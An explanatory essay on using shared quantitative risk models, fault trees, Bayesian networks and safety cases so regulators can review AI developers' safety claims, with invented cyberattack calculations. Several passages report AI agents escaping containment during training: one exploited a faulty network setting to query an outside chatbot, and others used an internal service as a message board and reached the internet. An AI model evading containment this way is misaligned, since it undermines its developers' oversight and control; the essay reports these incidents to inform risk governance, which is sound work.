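# Shared quantitative risk models for adversarial review in AI governance

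## What a risk model is and what AI developers hand to regulators now

A quantitative risk model uses stated assumptions to calculate an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Nuclear engineers, banks and health agencies have used such models for decades. Under the proposal for AI governance, a company that tells a regulator its AI system is safe enough would hand over the calculation behind that claim in a form the regulator can inspect, change and rerun. Reviewers assigned to find faults in the calculation would then examine it. At present, developers mostly give regulators written accounts. Whether models would help regulators do better is an open question, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

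The difference is easiest to see in a single claim. Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system that could help unskilled criminals break into company networks. (The case and its numbers are invented.) In prose, the developer's claim might run like this:

> Our safeguards block the great majority of requests for help with cyberattacks. The few people who get past them get only modest help, because most attacks fail for reasons the system cannot fix. We therefore judge that release adds little risk.

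As a calculation, it takes three lines:

1. 400 attackers a year seek the system's help, and 5% of them get past the safeguards: 20 assisted attacks.
2. The help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 6%: 20 × 0.05 = 1 additional successful attack a year.
3. A successful attack costs its victim $3 million on average: $3 million of additional harm a year.

A regulator reading the paragraph can ask what "the great majority" means, call for the test results, and send outside experts to check whether the assistance is modest. But if an expert reports that the safeguards are weaker than the developer thinks, the paragraph doesn't show how much weaker they would have to be before "low" became inaccurate.

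With the three lines, the regulator can work that out in a minute. Suppose it will not accept more than $10 million of additional harm a year. That figure is a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a decision changes. If the other inputs stay the same, the total reaches $10 million when about 17% of attackers get past the safeguards. The regulator now knows which test to order and what result would change its decision. It can also question the model's structure, such as the assumption in line 1 that each attacker tries once. If each makes ten independent tries, with a 5% chance of success each time, about 40% eventually get through and the harm rises to roughly $24 million a year. This version keeps the developer's 5% and changes only the assumption about how attackers behave. The prose relied on the single-try assumption without stating it.

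The paragraph is a narrative claim, meaning a safety claim argued in prose with no calculation a reader can rerun. The three lines are a very small risk model. Risk here means the probability of a harm together with its severity, as it does in safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) interprets the international guide to safety standards the same way. Line 2 counts only the successes that the AI system adds. This difference is usually called uplift, the harm expected with the AI system minus the harm expected without it.

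*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, divides risk modelling into mapping the causal paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Because people in the field also call the AI itself a model, the paper reserves "risk model" for the calculation and uses "AI system" for what is being assessed, including its tools and interfaces.

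A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case may or may not contain calculations, so it can fall anywhere between the paragraph and the three lines. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is an engineering method that breaks accidents into events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. The landmark example is the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the three lines apply the same logic on a small scale. Adversarial review is review by someone whose task is to find where the analysis fails. The regulator's question about repeated attempts was an example. A reviewer can also challenge a narrative claim this way, though the answer to a good objection will usually be more prose.

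### What the rules ask for

The European Union comes closest to explicitly asking for a risk model. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety provisions apply to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to modelling each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, and estimating its probability and severity. Measure 3.3 calls for risk-modelling methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define that phrase and that specialists do not agree on what the state of the art is.

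The Code also leaves open the form of the estimate, which may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. One developer can report a probability distribution and another a word such as "moderate", and both will meet the Code's requirement. The Code allows this because nobody has a defensible number for many of these risks, and a rule that required one would lead developers to submit numbers they couldn't defend. As a result, the EU's AI Office, which receives the developers' reports, may not be able to compare two of them.

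California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new system. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

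The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight; or the AI's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the size of the harm but specifies its likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material".

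The three-line calculation could not answer that kind of question, because it gives an average yearly loss and the definition concerns single disasters. A fourth line could add the share of successful attacks that do more than $1 billion of damage. If that share were 1 in 10,000, one additional success a year would mean roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an incident. The statute sets no numerical threshold for a "material" risk, so a developer and a regulator could agree on every input and still disagree about whether the risk is catastrophic in the legal sense.

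Like SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to write down how they handle severe risks and lets them choose how to calculate those risks. Ziosi counts New York and Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

None of the three prescribes a method, so a developer could satisfy any of them with or without an explicit risk model. None requires the developer to supply a file that the regulator can rerun, either. That matters most for the "verify" half of the Californian design. An official can check whether a company ran the tests it lists and followed its own framework, but it is harder to check whether the company's conclusion follows from those tests when the company used judgement to reach it.

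### What developers hand over in late 2026

The documents developers now produce grew out of voluntary promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and companies have since published safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared three companies in one version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three planned tests meant to bring out an AI system's full capabilities and set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards proved insufficient.

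These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger stricter requirements once an AI system has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a system reaches "High", the company does not deploy it until the associated risks have been "sufficiently minimized". At "Critical", the same standard also applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release the system. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

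OpenAI first applied the upper level, Critical, in 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1) that its Astra system met that threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Given access to Astra and a set of well-protected targets, another laboratory could check whether the system does what OpenAI describes. But a capability threshold, unlike a risk threshold, covers only what the system can do. It doesn't measure how many people would misuse the system, how often the safeguards would stop them, or how much damage would result. Those questions matter for the second judgement, whether safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but that judgement includes no quantity an outsider could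 recompute. The framework can also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after an unreleased system had reached outside computers during internal tests.

OpenAI has written a separate compliance document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It addresses the catastrophic risks of SB 53 and the systemic risks of the EU Act together, and covers offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The compliance document therefore relies on the same verbal thresholds.

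System cards, the most familiar of the published documents, accompany a release and report how the AI system did on tests of capability and safety. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have adopted such documentation unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. Where a test is public and the system is available, an outsider can repeat the test and compare scores, but cannot repeat the step from the scores to a statement about harm. In the cyberattack example, a system card might supply the 5% and perhaps something about the rise from 1% to 6%, but the number of attackers and the cost of an attack have to come from elsewhere.

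Risk reports take that further step in words. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, for example, argued from evidence about an AI system's inclinations, its abilities and the surrounding safeguards that the risk of sabotage with catastrophic results was very low, though not negligible. A reader can reject a step in such an argument but cannot work out what the verdict should be instead, because "very low" was not calculated.

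Safety cases are the newest of these documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

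The procedure in these guidelines comes closer to adversarial review than anything else a developer has described. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, sets out the steps. The safety case covers the training of the system's behaviour, its containment and its monitoring. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

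This is a serious arrangement, but a shared model would make disagreements easier to trace. Suppose the team and the dissenter read the same evidence, and the team rates the risk low while the dissenter rates it moderate. Unless each can show the steps from the evidence to the rating, the leaders must choose between two opinions without being able to find where the reasoning differs. The arrangement is also internal. Under the guidelines, the company's own oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check that it is sound. A regulator with only the published guidelines could not recompute the result of any particular case.

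OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) makes safety cases part of a longer procedure that runs from research through staff use to public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the details, including the kind of numbers a risk model needs. On September 20, an AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off an AI system's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

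The new control is a large improvement if most of the two and a half hours went on the mechanics of stopping the job, but cutting that step to 35 seconds changes little if most of the time went on deciding whether to stop. The figures alone do not show which it was. A risk model with separate lines for detection, the decision and the shutdown would require its author to state where the time went, and a reviewer could then ask for the logs.

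Outside assessors are beginning to work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine the company's systems and safeguards on site. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Even with generous access, an assessor could test the evidence but could not recompute a conclusion unless the developer had written down how it follows from that evidence.

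### The case for explicit models, and three doubts

These gaps are a reason to use explicit models. A calculation exposes assumptions because it can't run until every input has a value. Someone could write the paragraph about cyberattacks without deciding how many attackers there are or whether they try again, but line 1 required both decisions.

A calculation also makes thresholds enforceable. A regulator can hold a developer to "$10 million a year" but not to "sufficiently minimized", because two people with the same inputs will agree on whether the total exceeds $10 million. Most research on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, and Jackson and colleagues argue that without probabilities it is hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between safeguards.

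For review, the main benefit of a shared model is that it shows where people disagree. If the developer estimates $3 million and the regulator's expert estimates $24 million, they can go through the model line by line and find that they agree on every input and differ only on whether attackers try again, which somebody can study. Two experts who argue over whether the risk is "low" may never discover that they disagree about attackers trying again.

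Against this stand three doubts, and each is serious enough to sink the proposal if the evidence bears it out.

One doubt is that developers will game the estimate, since they have the most to gain from a low figure and usually choose the inputs. Suppose a developer shades each input in the same three lines slightly in its favour: 300 attackers instead of 400, 4% getting past the safeguards instead of 5%, a rise in the success rate of 4 percentage points instead of 5, and a cost of $2.5 million instead of $3 million. No input has changed by more than a quarter, and a reviewer would struggle to call any of them unreasonable, yet the estimate has fallen by 60%, to $1.2 million. A numerical threshold increases the temptation, because the developer knows exactly what figure it has to get under. Developers can shade prose too, and prose gives reviewers even less to check. The remaining doubt is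 whether reviewers who can see the inputs detect the shading in practice.

Another is false precision. "$3 million a year" looks like a measurement. Suppose each of the four inputs could realistically be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal (symmetrical in ratios), they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of nine either way, from about $330,000 to $27 million. The $10 million threshold falls inside that range, so nobody would know whether the release is acceptable. A good model displays the range, but officials and executives may remember only the $3 million, and then have more confidence in a decision than the word "low" would have given them.

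The doubt about missing scenarios is the most serious, because estimating the inputs more carefully cannot resolve it. A risk model adds up only the paths to harm that its authors thought of. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail, and that this condition does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Two incidents at OpenAI illustrate the problem. In July, 日本時事新聞 reports, AI agents that the company meant to keep apart used an internal service for fetching software components as a message board, and reached the internet through the same service. After OpenAI tightened its controls, the agent in the September 20 incident got out through the faulty network setting instead. A risk model written in June might have had a general entry for "containment fails", with a guessed probability, but it is much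 less likely to have named the two routes.

A safety case written in June would probably have missed them too, so the omission alone is not a reason to prefer prose. It matters to the choice between a risk model and a prose argument only if a total that omits a scenario misleads people more than an argument that omits it, or if an explicit list of paths makes it easier for reviewers to notice a missing one, either of which is possible.

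## Choosing the form: safety case, fault tree, Bayesian network or scenario model

To find a missing path to harm, a reviewer first needs to see which paths the developer considered, and some forms of analysis show these better than others. A safety case sets out an argument. Fault and event trees trace how failures combine. A Bayesian network shows how variables depend on one another and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. A scenario model multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues reports no consensus on which form suits which kind of AI risk. The invented cyberattack case fits all of them, which makes it easier to compare what a reviewer can change in each.

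### Safety cases

Britain adopted safety cases after a government committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that companies followed detailed rules without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect or soon afterwards. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes the new process, in which operators had to assess their own risks, choose controls and commission independent audits. Outdated rules are a particular worry in AI, where a rule about a specific test can become outdated within months.

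A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For the system in the cyberattack example, the top claim might be that release adds an acceptable amount of harm. Two lower claims could support it:

- The safeguards stop nearly everyone who wants help with an attack. The evidence is a test in which hired hackers tried to get past them.
- The few who get past gain little. The evidence is a trial that compared novices working with and without the system.

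The argument is that if few people get help and the help adds little, the additional harm is small. A reviewer can object to the evidence (perhaps the hackers had only two days), to a claim, or to the argument itself (a little help to a few people could still be disastrous if one of them attacks a hospital). The layout shows which conclusions each objection affects. But as with other prose arguments, a reviewer can't use a new test result to calculate a new total.

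*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes two further weaknesses. One false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Assessors may also define the setting more narrowly than the AI system's real use to keep the case manageable. For example, a case that covered only the developer's own chat website would leave out everyone who reaches the system through another company's software.

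### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. These combinations are built from AND gates, which require all the failures below them to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one.

Suppose the developer in the example adds a monitoring team that looks for suspicious accounts after the filter has let a request through. For a single attacker, the tree might look like this:

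- Top event: the attacker gets help and monitoring misses it (AND), about 1%
  - The attacker gets past the filter (OR), about 5%
    - by rewording requests, 4%
    - by using a stolen account that the filter exempts, 1%
  - Monitoring misses the attacker, 20%

The OR gate gives the chance that at least one route works: 1 − (0.96 × 0.99), or just under 5%. The AND gate multiplies that by 20%, giving just under 1%. Both steps assume the failures are independent, which a reviewer can test. For example, the stolen accounts may belong to trusted customers whom the monitoring team doesn't watch either. In that case, all attackers who use those accounts escape notice, along with a fifth of the others who get through, and the total rises to about 1.8%.

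The tree's structure has changed too. In the original tree, every minimal cut set (a set of failures just sufficient to cause the top event) contained two failures. Now one stolen account is enough. The developer would want to fix that even if all the percentages were guesses.

An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event to its possible outcomes. Of the 400 attackers in the example, 20 get past the filter. Monitoring stops 16 of them, and the other four continue. Each of those four has a 6% chance of success, which gives about one successful attack every four years. A reviewer could add a branch for alerts that arrive after the attacker has copied the useful material.

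Both kinds of tree work best when engineers know the parts of a system and how often they fail. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast an electricity grid, where analysts can combine the failure rates of generators and breakers, with a neural network, which nobody can divide up that way. Trees are therefore better suited to the equipment and procedures around an AI system than to its behaviour. The agent that escaped OpenAI's controls in September did so through a faulty network setting, and a fault tree handles that kind of fault well if somebody has thought to include it.

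### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and arrows run from influences to the variables they affect. Every node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives the node's probabilities for each combination of its influences' values.

In the example, an assisted attack might depend on whether the AI system gives expert-level help and whether the target has good defences. Suppose that both are even bets at the start, and that the table for success reads as follows:

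| Expert-level help? | Good defences? | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Yes | No | 16% |
| No | Yes | 1% |
| No | No | 3% |

The four rows are equally likely, so the overall chance is their average, 6%, as in the original calculation. If tests then establish that the help is at expert level, only the first two rows remain and the chance rises to 10%. Evidence about an outcome also changes the probability of its causes. If an assisted attack succeeds, the probability that the system gives expert-level help rises from 50% to 83%, because the expert rows contribute 20 of the table's 24 percentage points. A reviewer can change a cell, add an arrow, or enter a new finding and see how the probabilities at every other node respond.

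*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system has crossed a cyber risk threshold. Its case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. An illustrative network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering to whether an employee opens a malicious email.

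Data on AI phishing show why the connections in a Bayesian network matter. In a 2024 experiment, largely automated AI phishing got clicks from 54% of recipients, about the same as phishing by human experts, against 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI system detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Multiplying the 2.75% it missed by the 54% click rate suggests that about 1.5% of AI-written messages would get past such a detector and win a click. But this assumes that messages which fool the detector are no better than the rest at fooling people, which seems doubtful. A Bayesian network can represent that dependence with an arrow. Other figures are harder to use. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, to 1.13 million, but we can't tell from the count alone how much of the increase came from AI.

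Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation, which reruns a calculation many times with inputs drawn from their likely ranges, can both use expert estimates when data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks partly for this reason, and say Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical records. But at least one scenario method for AI already runs Monte Carlo simulations on expert estimates, so the advantage of Bayesian networks is smaller than they suggest. The estimates in a network's tables are still guesses, though they are easier to find there.

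The tables also grow quickly. A node with two yes-or-no influences needs four rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. If each of the ten has four possible levels, the table needs more than a million rows. Experts would have to supply most of the probabilities in those rows, or agree on a formula that generates them.

Standard networks can't contain feedback loops either, because no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. So they can't directly show defenders improving their filters, attackers adapting, and defenders responding again. A modeller can represent this by repeating the network for each month, but that requires many more tables. The phishing paper adds that yes-or-no nodes leave out partial successes, and that someone has to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. It also finds no standard method for turning an AI system's test results into probabilities,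 so that step still depends on judgement.

### Scenario models and risk bands

The three-line calculation in the cyberattack example is a scenario model. Its general form is:

expected harm = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The reviewer can change any factor, and the effect on the total is easy to follow.

In the original three lines, the AI changes only the probability of success. The workshop paper describes Barrett and colleagues' models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which AI can also raise the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, and the damage per attack. These factors multiply, so small increases in several of them can produce a large increase in expected losses. Without the system, 20 attacks a year with a 1% success rate and $3 million in damage per success give an expected annual loss of $0.6 million. If the system doubles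 the attacks to 40, raises the success rate to 6% and raises the damage to $4 million, the expected loss is $9.6 million. The uplift is $9 million, three times the original figure and just below the regulator's $10 million limit.

Simple multiplication can also hide dependence between steps. If an attack has five steps and the AI system has a 50% chance of managing each, its chance of completing all five is about 3% when the steps are independent, but 50% when one underlying skill decides them all. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. Modelling the dependence takes much more work as inputs are added, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45.

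Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because the total leaves out scenarios that nobody wrote down. This makes the estimates more useful for refusing a release than for approving one. If the listed scenarios already add up to more than $10 million, and the inputs aren't too pessimistic, the regulator has grounds to refuse. A total of $3 million is much weaker grounds for approval, because the missing scenarios could bring the true total above $10 million.

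Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce the number of missing scenarios by searching widely. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment into a spreadsheet workbook that takes assessors through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from the system doing something dangerous well as well as harm from its mistakes. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they accept less detail on each path in exchange for the wider search.

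To estimate how likely a path is, assessors break it into steps and multiply the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. They then assign the path to one of nine likelihood bands, most covering a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands. The workbook converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The bands avoid false precision, but they can hide a correction that matters. In the cyberattack example, the yearly chance of an attack that does more than $1 billion of damage was about 1 in 10,000. That severity falls in the second band, which starts at $200 million, and a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 gives risk level 3. If a reviewer points out that attackers can try ten times, the chance rises to about 8 in 10,000, which is in the same likelihood band, so the risk level is still 3. The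 same objection raised the expected harm from $3 million to $24 million, well past the regulator's limit.

A similar problem arises when the workbook combines scenarios. Its headline rating for each group is the highest level of any scenario in it, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. But ten separate scenarios with a 1 in 5,000 chance each have a combined chance of about 1 in 500, which would put them one level higher, and the headline rating wouldn't show this. A reader could notice it from another output, which counts the scenarios in each combination of bands. The published workbook was an early version in initial user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that another team might not reproduce its risk levels exactly.

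### Risk models as evidence in a safety case

A developer can use a safety case and a quantitative risk model together. In the workshop paper's approach, the risk model provides causal paths, probabilities and severities as evidence, and the safety case organises that evidence into an argument for a decision. This is close to existing engineering practice, since conventional safety cases already use fault tree results as evidence.

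In the example, the top claim could become "release adds less than $10 million of harm a year", with the scenario model as evidence. The safety case would then need further claims to justify relying on the model, for instance that the scenarios cover the main routes to harm and that the hired hackers resemble real criminals. The model's own calculations can't establish such claims. Correcting a wrong input changes the total, but a reviewer who shows that the hackers were nothing like real criminals casts doubt on whether to trust the total at all.

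Evidence can also pass in the other direction. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that a finding from a safety case or a test, such as a 30% success rate at getting past a filter, can inform a probability in the risk model. Reviewers should check for circular reasoning when this happens. If the 5% in the cyberattack model comes from the developer's claim that its safeguards work, the model's low total can't count as separate evidence for that claim.

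Placing a model inside a safety case does not fix the weaknesses of safety cases. The most serious is confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts this first among the criticisms made by Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) observes that certification usually depends on whether the risk of specific losses is acceptable, but that regulators differ greatly in how they decide this and what evidence they require. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other complaints, including a lack of guidance on building good arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty.

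The usual example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote that the safety case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", and called it essentially a paperwork exercise. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety".

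One disastrous safety case doesn't show that the form is at fault, and a fault tree can also miss a key danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

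The same bias can skew the inputs of a risk model. One remedy is the "risk case" described by Wisakanto and colleagues, a response to this kind of criticism in which the developer has to show how unsafe a system remains after all its controls.

### Do numbers and explicit structure improve judgement?

Some researchers have tried to improve safety cases by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves, which is different from the chance of an accident. Graydon and Holloway at NASA examined 12 such techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used related theories that represent doubt separately from disbelief, and one used a weighted average.

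For each technique, they first tried to reproduce its inventors' own example. They then looked for a case, where possible a variation on that example, in which the technique gave an implausible answer, and found one for nine of the 12. Only two techniques came with any empirical assessment. For the rest, the usual support was a single worked example with a plausible result.

Averaging confidence in an argument's premises can overstate confidence in its conclusion. Suppose a program is safe only if its specification is correct and the proof that it meets the specification is also correct. If an analyst has 10% confidence in the specification and 100% in the proof, a simple average gives 55%, but confidence that the program is safe should be no higher than 10%.

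Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems. A newer method avoids the counterexamples, according to its designers, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a trial with working safety engineers. The finding does not directly count against risk models, which estimate events in the world, but the AI proposals have the same gap in their evidence. The phishing network is illustrative and the workbook was still in early testing, so neither has yet been shown to improve decisions. Habli and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether most safety activities are effective.

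BARD, a project funded by the American intelligence community's research agency, ran the most relevant experiments on whether explicit structure helps people reason. In its main trial, small teams that built Bayesian networks together online did better on a series of probability problems than individuals who worked alone with ordinary office software. An earlier BARD experiment found that building networks also helped people who worked alone, so teamwork probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

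These results support using explicit models when people have good evidence but struggle to combine it. They give less support for using them to assess AI risk. The project's researchers wrote the problems, which had correct answers that a well-built network could calculate. The main trial also tested several changes at once, since the teams had training and colleagues as well as networks. A regulator reviewing an AI developer's model usually faces a harder task, because nobody knows the right inputs and the model's author may want a particular answer.

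### Matching the form to the decision

A fault tree is often enough for a decision about one safeguard, such as whether trusted accounts should skip monitoring, because it can reveal a single point of failure even when the probabilities are rough. A small Bayesian network is more useful when a regulator expects to revisit a decision as test results and incident reports come in, provided someone has time to maintain the network. If the legal limit is a sum of money or a number of deaths, a scenario model gives an answer in those units most directly. The bands of Wisakanto and colleagues suit a first pass over a new AI system to find out which risks need a fuller model. A release decision usually draws on several of these analyses, and on fixed limits that apply however low the estimated probability is, so it needs a safety case to combine them.

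It can also help to model the same risk in more than one form. The workshop participants expected the field to need several models, and the workshop paper argues that agreement about which measures work best may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. In the cyberattack case, the estimated harm might be $3 million a year in one model and $24 million in another, but in both, better monitoring might reduce it more than a stricter filter. The developer could then choose monitoring with some confidence, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the harm was below $10 million.

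## Building the model and estimating its inputs

An estimate can show whether harm falls below a limit only if its inputs are reasonably accurate, and nobody has measured most of the inputs that matter for AI. For instance, there is no data on how many criminals would attack more companies if an AI system helped them. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed public attempts to estimate such inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues treat the method as one of the two leading proposals in the field, though several of them work at SaferAI.

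The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that multiply to give the yearly harm.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on those indicators.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total.

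### Scenarios, factors and the baseline

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For attackers, SaferAI uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level is amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, and the highest is the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SaferAI cut the 560 possible combinations to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. It favored attacks that have often happened and kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

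The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a small company's invoice payments to a state espionage unit that steals missile designs. Two pairs differ mainly in the size of the target: ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. SaferAI included these pairs to see whether AI lets attackers go after bigger targets.

SaferAI picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so a finding that AI helps in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The selection also leans towards attacks that have happened before, and SaferAI concedes that entirely new AI-enabled attacks would need a different approach.

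Each scenario has four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. SaferAI divides the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour under 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. For each step, experts estimate the chance of success among attackers who completed the previous step, so the chances can be multiplied.

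An attacker can complete some steps by more than one route. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 40% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the attacker can try both and the routes are independent, the chance of success is 58%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is between 30% and 40%. SaferAI has a separate rule for each case.

Other simplifications can hide what AI contributes. SaferAI often gives preparatory steps such as reconnaissance a 100% chance of success, because an attacker who fails at them never launches an attack. If AI improves reconnaissance, the improvement has to appear as a higher chance of success in later steps. A reader who looked only at the reconnaissance estimate would wrongly conclude that AI did not improve reconnaissance.

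An invented example, much smaller than SaferAI's models, shows how the arithmetic works. (It is separate from the earlier example with 400 attackers.) Suppose 100 criminal groups carry out ransomware attacks without AI, and each makes 10 attempts a year. An attack has three steps:

- getting into the network, with a 0.20 chance of success
- gaining administrator rights, 0.50
- encrypting the files, 0.40

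The chance of completing all three is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04. The 1,000 attempts therefore produce 40 successful attacks a year. At $2 million each, the baseline harm is $80 million a year.

SaferAI took its real baselines from police and government reports, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. These sources are incomplete because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Different sources also give very different values for the same statistic. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, but SaferAI worries that seeing a finished model may have biased the reviewers towards it.

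SaferAI tested this kind of review on one expert. It falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the expert that some values might be false. It raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested about 60%. It raised the chance of gaining higher privileges from 70% to 90%, which the expert said felt "a little high". It cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, but the expert did not expect that step to be much of an obstacle.

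All three reactions were in the right direction, which is encouraging. But reviewers don't normally get such a warning, and SaferAI could not have known from "a little high" to go back to 70%.

### Estimating what AI adds

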